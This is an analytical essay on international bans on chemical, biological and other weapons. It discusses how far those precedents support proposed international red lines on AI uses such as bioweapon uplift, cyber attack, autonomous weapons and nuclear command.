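# International prohibitions on the most dangerous uses of AI, and the precedents of biological and chemical weapons

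## What a weapons prohibition is, and which AI uses are in question

An international prohibition on a weapon is an agreement among states, by treaty or common understanding, not to use it, and sometimes not to make or keep it either. The best-known cases are chemical and biological weapons. Nearly every state has given up both, while nine states still have nuclear weapons. Over roughly the past decade, diplomats, researchers and campaigners have proposed similar bans on particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI), often modeled on the chemical and biological bans. How good a model those bans are depends on why states accepted them and why most have kept to them, and scholars disagree about both.

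### Norm, taboo, treaty and custom

Political scientists mostly agree that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). For weapons, the actors are states, and a prohibition norm is their shared expectation that no state should use a certain weapon or commit a certain act, whether or not a treaty says so. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, complained that policy discussions and press reports often call other policy instruments norms. A rule that a government announces for itself becomes a norm only when other governments expect the same conduct of one another.

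Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the excuses it produces. For example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but felt obliged to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. This evidence is indirect, and a government may offer excuses only to placate its allies, but in that case at least the allies must hold the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on separating the norm from the conduct, because if "there is a norm against gas" meant only "states do not use gas", the norm could not explain why they do not.

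A taboo is a prohibition norm so strong that leaders hardly consider breaking it, whatever the advantage. The usual example is the first use of nuclear weapons. In March 1955 President Eisenhower told a press conference that they should be "used just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The political scientist Tannenwald writes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 senior American officials gave little serious discussion to using them, and in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* she calls their use "practically unthinkable" today. She defines the taboo as the belief about nuclear use rather than the long record of non-use, because that record could have other causes, such as fear of retaliation or luck. Realists, the scholars who explain world politics by power and material interest, answer that fear and interest explain non-use without any taboo. Tannenwald claims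 only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, and she calls it "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition".

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969; published by the Dutch government as *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht*) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 member states.

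Customary international law can bind states that have signed no treaty. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires both a general practice and acceptance by states that the practice is law. For example, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, conclude from state practice that custom forbids the use of biological weapons in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the same view of chemical weapons. According to its short treaty guide, *1993 chemical weapons convention*, the customary ban applies to every state and every armed group, including those that never joined the treaty. These are expert interpretations of state practice, and governments can dispute them.

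A weapon is often subject to a norm, a treaty and custom together, but one can exist without the others. The European powers renounced gas shells in 1899, but used gas on a vast scale in the First World War. Germany began at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call technically allowable because the treaty covered only gas released from projectiles. Both sides later fired gas in shells, which the treaty plainly forbade. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly went on developing them until defectors exposed the programme.

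The nuclear case is the reverse, because a norm against use exists without a treaty behind it. No nuclear-armed state has accepted a legal duty never to use its nuclear weapons. More than 120 non-nuclear states voted in 2017 for a treaty that bans the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Restraint can even occur without much of a norm. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre attribute most restraint of this kind to fear of retaliation in kind.

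Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like these that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. That may go too far, since we cannot tell from a handful of examples what states would have done without the treaties. They also grant that a written text helps governments coordinate and know what to expect. They cite a broader study by the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that a breach by one side almost always led to a breach by the other.

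But Tannenwald notes in *The Great Unraveling* that norms can survive some violations, and that scholars disagree about how many it takes to destroy one. After Syria used chemical weapons, the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. They still expected compliance and treated Syria as a violator.

### Use, possession and development

Bans also differ in what they forbid. A ban on use forbids firing or releasing the weapon but lets states keep stockpiles. A ban on possession requires states to destroy what they have. A ban on development covers the research, testing and production that lead to a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt only with use, while the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also forbid making and storing the weapons. Many arms treaties are not bans. New START, for example, let the United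 States and Russia keep nuclear missiles but capped the number.

What a treaty forbids affects how easily anyone can catch a violator. Using a weapon leaves wreckage and casualties, but a stockpile may be hidden in a guarded depot, and development may look from outside like the work of an ordinary laboratory or factory. A ban on possession or development therefore tends to depend more on inspectors or spies than a ban on use does, although the land mine ban has no formal inspections and relies on states to report on the elimination of their stocks. The weakness of a ban on use alone is that states still have the weapons. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying the Geneva Protocol that it would cease to bind them if any country broke it.

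States may also forbid a weapon in all circumstances or only in some. According to Lamberth and Scharre, complete bans have generally fared better in war because each side can tell at once whether the other has broken them. Their main example of a partial rule that failed is the attempt to spare cities from bombing. Germany and Britain both hoped for restraint at the start of the Second World War, and for a while they attacked only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. This matters for AI because every serious proposal is for a partial ban, since nobody expects states to give up AI altogether.

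A 1995 protocol on laser weapons is a partial ban that has held so far. It prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Because the ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do, it does not limit a laser's power or cover rangefinders and surgical lasers.

### The weapons and the dates

A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxic action of a chemical on the body. Chlorine damages the lungs, mustard gas blisters the skin and airways, and sarin disrupts the nerves that control breathing. A biological weapon spreads disease with a living agent or a virus, such as the anthrax bacterium or the smallpox virus. The agent multiplies inside its victims, and a contagious one can spread to people the attacker did not mean to harm, including the attacker's own side. Toxins lie between the two because they are poisons that living things produce, such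 as ricin from castor beans, but they do not multiply or spread from person to person. Both modern conventions cover them.

Much of the material for chemical and biological weapons has ordinary uses. Chlorine, which Germany released at Ypres, also purifies drinking water, and a laboratory that grows a dangerous bacterium may be working on a vaccine. This potential for both peaceful and hostile use is called dual use. It is why a state cannot simply outlaw the ingredients, and why outsiders find it hard to tell an honest programme from a weapons programme.

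At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, did the same for chemical weapons and added a system of inspection.

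### The AI uses in question

AI is an unusually dual-use technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, and they liken a ban on all military AI to 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". States at that time did attempt narrower rules on submarines, exploding bullets and gas. Today's proposals are similarly narrow. They set red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that states would prohibit outright. Four uses are closest to existing weapons law.

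- **Help with biological and chemical weapons.** The fear is that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could give a terrorist group enough skill to make a weapon that it could not make unaided. Specialists call such added ability uplift.
- **Cyber attack.** AI could let an attacker break into power grids, hospitals or even nuclear command systems faster and on a larger scale than human hackers can.
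- **Autonomous weapons.** These are commonly described as weapons that, once someone has activated them, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the fear is that they will kill people when no human being has made the decision or can answer for it.
- **Nuclear command.** If AI systems take part in the decision to launch, a false alarm or a software fault could start a nuclear war before anyone has time to stop it.

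Diplomacy has advanced unevenly across the four uses. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments with very different political systems now identify the same dangers. It reports that almost no government disputes the biological and chemical risk, and that government analysts have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyber attacks. The commentary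 argues for a global compact, so it may overstate the agreement, and the steps it describes are mostly tests before release and duties to report incidents, which fall well short of a prohibition.

The four uses also differ in whether the technology is military or commercial, a difference on which the older treaties offer little guidance. Autonomous weapons and nuclear command belong to a state's own armed forces, as gas shells did. Help with a pathogen or a cyber attack could come from a commercial product that millions of people use for harmless work. A ban on possession makes little sense for these last two uses, because it would ban the general-purpose model itself. A treaty between states would also reach the company that built the model only through each state's domestic laws. The United Nations handles military and non-military AI separately. According to Bruun and colleagues, the scientific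 panel and the Global Dialogue on AI that it set up in 2025 cover only non-military AI.

### Three explanations of why bans succeed

Scholars have offered three main explanations of why some weapons bans succeed and others fail. The first is that stigma makes a ban succeed, because states come to see the weapon as so shameful that using it would disgrace them. The second is that states ban only what they can do without, so a ban succeeds when the weapon was never worth much to their armies. The third is that a ban succeeds when each state can check whether the others are cheating without exposing its own military secrets.

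Many writers combine these explanations. Lamberth and Scharre, for instance, weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness and then ask whether states can verify a ban. But the explanations lead to different priorities for AI. Someone who believes in stigma would focus on public condemnation, someone who believes in low usefulness would seek bans on AI applications that militaries do not much want, and someone who believes in detection would work on inspection methods first.

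Explanations of why weapons bans hold disagree most about militarily useful weapons. A ban on such a weapon can hold if stigma is what counts, even when breaking it would win a battle, but it will fail if usefulness is what counts. The natural evidence for the second view is that states have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible than gas. The explanations also disagree about bans without inspection. Shame or indifference might keep states compliant without inspectors, whereas anyone who stresses detection expects at least one state to cheat. The hardest question to settle is whether the stigma or the lack of military need came first. Armies may have given up gas because the world found it disgusting, or the world may have been free to find it disgusting because armies had so little need of it.

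## The view that stigma makes prohibitions

Most scholars who put stigma first are constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what governments want as well as how they pursue it. They think stigma can harden into a taboo, which is stronger than a dislike of bad publicity, so they have to explain how that could happen among states that answer to no higher authority.

### The life cycle of a norm

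The best-known explanation comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, who divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. A tipping point separates emergence from cascade.

A norm emerges because particular people push for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs, and their main example is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross. Dunant wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and he had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs rarely have any power over governments, so they rely on persuasion, naming a problem, dramatising it and trying to make a normal practice look wrong. They also need an organisation to work from. When the ICRC appealed against gas in February 1918, calling the new weapons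 "barbarous inventions", its fifty years of work with the wounded gave it standing.

The tipping point comes when enough states have adopted the norm for the rest to follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody can predict the exact number, but that it is rarely less than about a third of all states. By 1930, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those then existing. Reaching that number had taken more than eighty years, and some 48 more countries followed in the next twenty. The land mine ban spread much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, again close to a third, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had accepted the treaty by December.

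Some states matter more than others to the spread of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also matter for its moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. But a norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the mine ban did even though the United States refused to join. Petrova, who studied the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can even spread *because* great powers oppose it.

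During the cascade, states adopt the norm even where no one at home demands it. Governments that already hold the norm praise those that join and censure or sanction those that don't, while campaigners publicise violations. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that leaders give in partly because they want to belong and be well thought of, and partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Few governments today debate whether slavery is useful. Professional training helps fix a norm because each new generation of officers or doctors learns it as part of the job.

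Many norms never get that far. Finnemore and Sikkink report several ideas about which ones do, and two matter for weapons. Clear, specific norms seem to do better than vague ones. So do norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when few steps separate the act from the injury.

### How gas became a special case

The political scientist Richard Price has made the most detailed case that stigma explains the ban on gas. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, traces the chemical taboo through a series of historical accidents. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 renounced gas shells before anyone had developed them, largely because they did not expect the promise to matter. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare services in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas. The industry wanted protective tariffs, and the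 services wanted to avoid being abolished. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening stories, and the publicity led to new demands for a ban.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban instead. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it merely repeated earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. On this account, no government ever weighed the advantages and disadvantages of gas and decided to give it up. Each ban drew its authority from earlier ones, including the Hague declaration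 that had proved worthless in the First World War.

Price's evidence that the taboo then grew stronger is that violators stopped defending gas as no crueller than other weapons. In 1915 the Germans openly defended chlorine as no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that blinding an enemy with gas for an hour was kinder than bayoneting him. Italy did not make that argument when it gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, and neither did Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, and then claimed a right to defend itself while professing support for the general rule. In an interview for the history programme BackStory (*Segment from Rules of Engagement*), Price said that these denials oddly strengthened the idea that using gas is aberrant. A sceptic can answer that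 Iraq still used gas, so the stigma changed its public statements more than its tactics.

Price and Tannenwald have a better argument about the fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for why the main powers did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War. They ask why leaders would fear gas in return more than firebombing or submarine attacks on merchant ships, which they were willing to risk. Their answer is that governments had already set gas apart from other weapons, so using it would cross a significant line. They add that armies were badly prepared for gas warfare partly because its bad name had kept it from becoming standard equipment. If they are right, the stigma had shaped the military options long before anyone had to choose among them, and historians cannot simply treat fear and unreadiness as explanations separate from morality.

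The taboo was also tied to ideas about which states were civilised. The Hague declaration bound its members only in wars with one another, and they saw themselves as the civilised states. Italy justified gassing Ethiopians by claiming that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. Price wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013) that he does not think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. He still wants to uphold the taboo, though he accepts that it has helped make conventional weapons look normal. This position is unusual for a defender of the ban, but it follows from his history of the taboo. If gas is not uniquely horrible, then people created the taboo and might create others.

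### The nuclear evidence

Tannenwald tries to show a taboo operating inside a government, and she distinguishes three effects. A taboo forbids an act, here the first use of nuclear weapons. It also creates categories, such as "weapons of mass destruction" and the "civilized" state that would not use them. And it can draw attention away from whatever falls outside those categories, so heavy conventional bombing may seem acceptable by comparison.

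She read what American officials told each other in private. If only material interests mattered, they should have talked about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo also mattered, some of them should have said that using the bomb was wrong, or complained that others thought so. She chose four conflicts in which the enemy could not strike back with nuclear weapons, so that fear of nuclear retaliation could not fully explain their decisions.

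In 1945 almost no one in President Truman's government thought the atomic bomb needed special justification. By November 1950, during the Korean War, a State Department official warned that the world saw it as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The clearest evidence of the taboo comes from officials who opposed it. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". He said this in a closed meeting and had no reason to invent a constraint he wanted to remove.

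But in May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including with atomic weapons, if the peace talks failed. The talks succeeded within weeks. Tannenwald concedes that the outcome was partly luck, and claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and bought time. Her case is stronger for Vietnam, where American leaders never came close to using nuclear weapons even though they lost a long war to a country that had none. Even there, officials worried that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint was moral.

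### Grafting, and a ban made in advance

New norms compete with existing beliefs, and they spread more easily when campaigners can attach them to something people already accept. Scholars call this grafting. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of activists who made little progress against "female circumcision", because many societies approve of circumcising boys. They won far more support after they renamed the practice "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women, which tied their campaign to a better-established set of norms.

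Weapons bans depend heavily on grafting, which means attaching a new prohibition to an established one. Diplomats in 1925 could present the Geneva Protocol as a restatement of the Hague ban, and the Protocol's text then extended the prohibition on gas to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The prohibition on gas itself drew on a much older disgust at poison. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, finds that military manuals have long treated poisoning as criminal rather than soldierly conduct, and connects this with the treachery and invisibility of poisoning. Germ weapons share both qualities, so they were easy to place under the old rule even though few people had seen one used.

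The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that grafting can produce a ban without any experience of the weapon. States adopted it before any army had brought such lasers into general service, so campaigners could not show the public large numbers of blinded soldiers. The ICRC and other advocates argued from the established principle that weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering, and from most people's dread of going blind. States added the ban to an existing convention on inhumane conventional weapons and also forbade members to transfer the lasers to others.

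This precedent appeals to advocates of AI bans because it suggests that people need not wait for a catastrophe. But the timing can't be the whole explanation. The Hague delegates also banned gas shells in advance, and their ban collapsed within sixteen years. An early ban is also easy to accept for reasons that have little to do with stigma, since no army relies on the weapon yet and few officers will oppose giving it up.

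### The argument applied to AI

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline governments look unlikely to meet. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. The signatories also include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

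The organisers offer examples of red lines but do not insist on any of them. They suggest that states forbid handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, releasing inadequately controlled AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Other examples concern mass surveillance, the manipulation of large populations, and systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

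The organisers deliberately base many of their proposed red lines on precedents. They tie the one on weapons of mass destruction to the biological and chemical conventions. For nuclear launch decisions they cite the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should stay in control, and for mass surveillance they cite a recommendation that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. These precedents differ greatly in strength, because the conventions bind their members and a UNESCO recommendation does not.

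In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, the campaign is still at the emergence stage. Its signatories are norm entrepreneurs with a good platform, but the threshold of a third of the UN's members would be about 65 governments, and the published list of signatories includes no national government. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop, though people who attend a workshop on red lines probably agree more than governments do. Leaving the red lines undefined makes the appeal easier to sign, but if clear norms are more likely to succeed, the campaigners will eventually need wording that specifies when a government has broken the rule.

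The idea that people react most strongly when few steps separate an act from an injury also suggests that stigma will work unevenly across AI uses. An autonomous weapon kills its victim directly, while a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen is several human decisions away from any death. Grafting may make up for some of the weaker reaction to the chatbot, since anyone accused of helping to make a biological weapon already faces a strong stigma, but there is no equally old taboo against cyber attacks.

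Before the Global Call, scientists had already proposed several red lines in the IDAIS Beijing statement of March 2024, which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. They included limits on AI systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. Agreement among experts from rival countries helps the stigma argument because members of a profession can spread a norm across borders and teach it to newcomers. However, the scientists' signatures do not commit their governments to these limits.

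The most explicit appeal for a taboo comes from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a developer of frontier AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls for "an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI", by which he mainly means tools of repression. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but he is less certain about fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies could use them to defend themselves. He proposes that democracies first forbid the abuses at home and then use that precedent abroad. He also suggests that large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity.

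Many international norms began as domestic ones, so starting at home fits the record. The taboo's target is a difficulty, however. Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, wants to deny China advanced chips, and describes the norm he wants as one against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A prohibition norm depends on a shared expectation, and the governments that find mass surveillance most useful would have to share this one. Price recounts that several Arab states opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention because they saw a double standard in giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. But they did not defend the use of gas, so resentment of the states behind a rule need not destroy the rule. Amodei also admits that politics has turned against international norms.

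### Explaining successes after the fact

A common complaint about this approach is that its supporters start from bans that worked, look back for a norm and credit the norm with the ban. In the reading notes *Finnemore and Sikkink*, Brown accuses the pair of tautology for writing that slavery could not have existed unless people believed in it. As Brown reads them, they use slavery as evidence for a norm and then use the norm to explain slavery. Finnemore and Sikkink concede a related weakness, that scholars have no criteria for predicting where or when a norm will tip. The one-third figure comes largely from looking back at norms that did tip.

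Defenders reply that careful studies measure the norm separately from the behaviour. Tannenwald's evidence for the taboo is what officials said, and she finds the taboo even in 1953, when Eisenhower was planning to break it. She also studies the United States' use of the bomb in 1945, and her argument could have failed if officials had talked then as they did later. Finnemore and Sikkink discuss the temperance movement, which never reached a tipping point, although many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage and against slavery also campaigned against alcohol, with similar energy and organisation. They think it failed because drinking did not seem to harm innocent people in the way that slavery did.

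This answers the charge of tautology fairly well, at least for Tannenwald, but it helps less with prediction. The explanation of temperance was itself made after the fact, and Price disputes its premise, denying that the inherent horror of gas explains the taboo. A firmer test would list the weapons that campaigners tried to stigmatise, including those that armies kept using, and check whether the strength of the stigma predicted the result better than the weapon's military value did. Supporters most often cite the bans on gas, land mines and blinding lasers, and critics say that armies could manage without all three.

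## The view that states ban only what they can do without

Sceptics think the stigma argument gets the order of events backwards, and that armies first conclude they can fight without a weapon and governments then call it inhumane. They accept that people find gas disgusting, but doubt that disgust would have stopped anyone from using it if gas had won wars.

### Unreliable, replaceable or useful to the weak

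*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison to the atomic bomb, and concludes that a weapon's effectiveness may matter more than anything else to whether regulation succeeds. Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, suspects that the chemical and biological bans owe as much to the weapons' "relative ineffectiveness" as to the suffering they cause. Gas is slow and expensive, it lingers, and it can blow back over the troops who released it.

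Even an effective weapon may be easy to give up if another one does the same job. Watts compares gas with incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers. Both can reach soldiers inside a bunker, but he considers portable incendiaries far superior because they involve less delay and less danger to the attacker's own side. States eventually banned gas completely, but their 1980 protocol on incendiaries limits use near civilians and otherwise lets armies use them against enemy soldiers. Burning to death is about as horrible as choking on gas, so horror alone can't explain why states treated the two weapons differently.

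In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer study that preceded their article, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make a similar point about blinding lasers. The ban still allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so armies can still use lasers to put an enemy out of action.

Strong states also have a motive to condemn weapons that help the weak. Popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139. Scharre and Lamberth think it more likely that nobles feared a weapon with which a barely trained commoner could kill an armoured knight than that people were revolted by killing from a distance, since ordinary bows had a longer range and nobody had objected to them. Britain had a similar reason to want submarines banned, because they threatened its surface fleet. Sceptics explain President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 in the same way, arguing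 that a nuclear power had little use for a weapon that poorer countries might be able to afford.

This motive explains who proposes a ban better than it explains which bans succeed, because the weak have good reason to keep a weapon that helps them. Crossbows were widely used by the end of the 12th century, and Watts finds that few, if any, attempts to suppress disruptive weapons have worked. The best counterexample is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunsmiths under government control after ending the country's civil wars. For long periods they allowed production of no more than about 300 guns a year, and firearms remained marginal for some 250 years. But the shoguns were governing their own country, not bargaining with rivals, and in 1853 American warships arrived with guns far more powerful than Japan's coastal cannon.

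### Military value against horribleness

Scharre and Lamberth turn these ideas into a framework with two parts, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. They define horribleness broadly, to include cruel wounds, harm to civilians, a risk of provoking war in a crisis, and disruption of the political order. Military value counts most, because states want security above all.

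Feasibility is whether states could keep to the limit if they wanted it. They need a clear rule, the practical ability to follow it, and a way to see whether others are following it. It also helps if only a few countries' agreement is essential. Submarine warfare shows why the ability to comply matters. The old rules required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Germany tried to obey at first in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

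Scharre and Lamberth are less sceptical than Watts. They reject as "oversimplified" the claim that states can never ban a useful weapon, and their main example is gas. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and worsen their aim. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted, but that for most states the suffering and the fear of retaliation outweigh the advantage.

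### What the historical record contains

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and give a verdict on each. The verdicts fall into seven groups.

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, sometimes with a qualification | 16 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica, poisoned bullets |
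| Generally or largely successful | 9 | Biological Weapons Convention, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas shells (1899), submarine warfare |
| Short-lived | 3 | Bombs dropped from balloons, limits on navies |
| Collapsed in a multipolar world | 3 | Intermediate-range missiles |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned or barbed arrows |

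Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 succeeded wholly or mostly. A new proposal doesn't necessarily have the same 60 per cent chance of success, because the list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to control. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. The list also counts some treaties more than once and includes two domestic firearms measures, one of them Japan's.

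The table has no column for military value, so it can't be used to test the sceptical view directly, but it does list motives. In twelve cases the only motive was to avoid unnecessary suffering, which in practice meant sparing soldiers needlessly cruel wounds. Of the ten with known outcomes, eight succeeded wholly or mostly. In another eight cases the only motive was to reduce civilian casualties, and only two of those, the modern bans on land mines and cluster munitions, succeeded wholly or mostly.

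A sceptic can explain this by how easily armies could replace each weapon. An army can switch to another bullet if one causes needless suffering, but armies in the World Wars had no substitute for bombers or submarines. The simplicity of the rules may also partly explain the pattern, since most of the failed rules on civilian casualties allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others.

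The verdicts can also go out of date. The Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* (2025) describes an erosion of the norms against land mines and cluster munitions, and warns that armies may rely more heavily on both weapons. Watts had already noted that the United States, Russia and China, which invested most in these weapons, resisted the bans. Both points fit the sceptical view, though two producers of mines, Britain and France, joined the mine ban.

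### The case that an AI agreement is premature

James Lewis applied this kind of scepticism to AI in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Researchers in the United States had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, and their work prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis thinks such calls express emotion and concern more than a workable policy.

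His first objection is that governments do not see the threat in the same way. The Cuban missile crisis led to a generation of arms agreements because Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and feared another. He sees nothing comparable with AI. He thinks that China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development, and that neither China nor Russia seemed willing to negotiate seriously.

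Lewis also expects too many parties to join the talks, each making agreement harder. The United States and China might want to bargain alone, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would insist on taking part. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not let technology executives participate as equals of governments.

Even governments that wanted to ban a dangerous use of AI would struggle to write the rule. An agreement could be a political promise not to use AI research to develop advanced biological weapons. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents would need to support such a promise. Or an agreement could set technical thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for the range and payload of exported missiles. Lewis thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last.

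He bases this argument on the claim that "AI is not a weapon". It can improve existing weapons and perhaps help create new ones, so he would amend the agreements that already cover those weapons, and he doubts AI will ever need its own treaty. He adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI changes neither problem.

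The argument is strongest against a new treaty on state weapons programmes, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids governments to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. The argument is weaker on terrorism, because a group that doesn't care about its own survival may not mind an agent that spreads back to it. Lewis also understates past use when he says that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

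His claim about threat perception conflicts with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's finding that almost no government disputes the biological danger. Both could be right, because a government may accept that a danger is real and still think falling behind in AI would be worse.

### Negotiating to slow the leader

Some sceptics suspect that a rival would propose limits because they would hurt the leading country. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to suggest thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He thinks China may be tempted to enter AI talks to hamper American progress.

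Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the charge more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it trails the United States in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and a general slowdown would help it catch up. They also expect China to cheat. They say that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the means to make them, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

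The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, draws a milder conclusion. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks between the United States and China but warns them against signing binding limits. Its main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted battleship building. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built as it liked, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. R Street concludes that the treaty favoured the country willing to abandon it, although the United States outbuilt Japan during the war.

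States often propose rules that suit them, so the charge of bad faith is plausible, but it doesn't show that a rule must fail. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much, and Scharre and Lamberth still count the treaties that capped their nuclear arsenals as successful. Both countries valued those weapons highly and would not give them up, but they accepted limits on their numbers. This suggests that the sceptical view fits outright bans better than arms control in general.

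The charge is also stronger against some AI proposals than others. A cap on the computing power used to train models would hurt the leading country most. A promise not to use AI to make nerve gas would barely affect the race, provided that governments could separate that use from permitted ones. Dodge and Hochberg would deny that governments can, because the same technology serves both weapons programmes and ordinary business.

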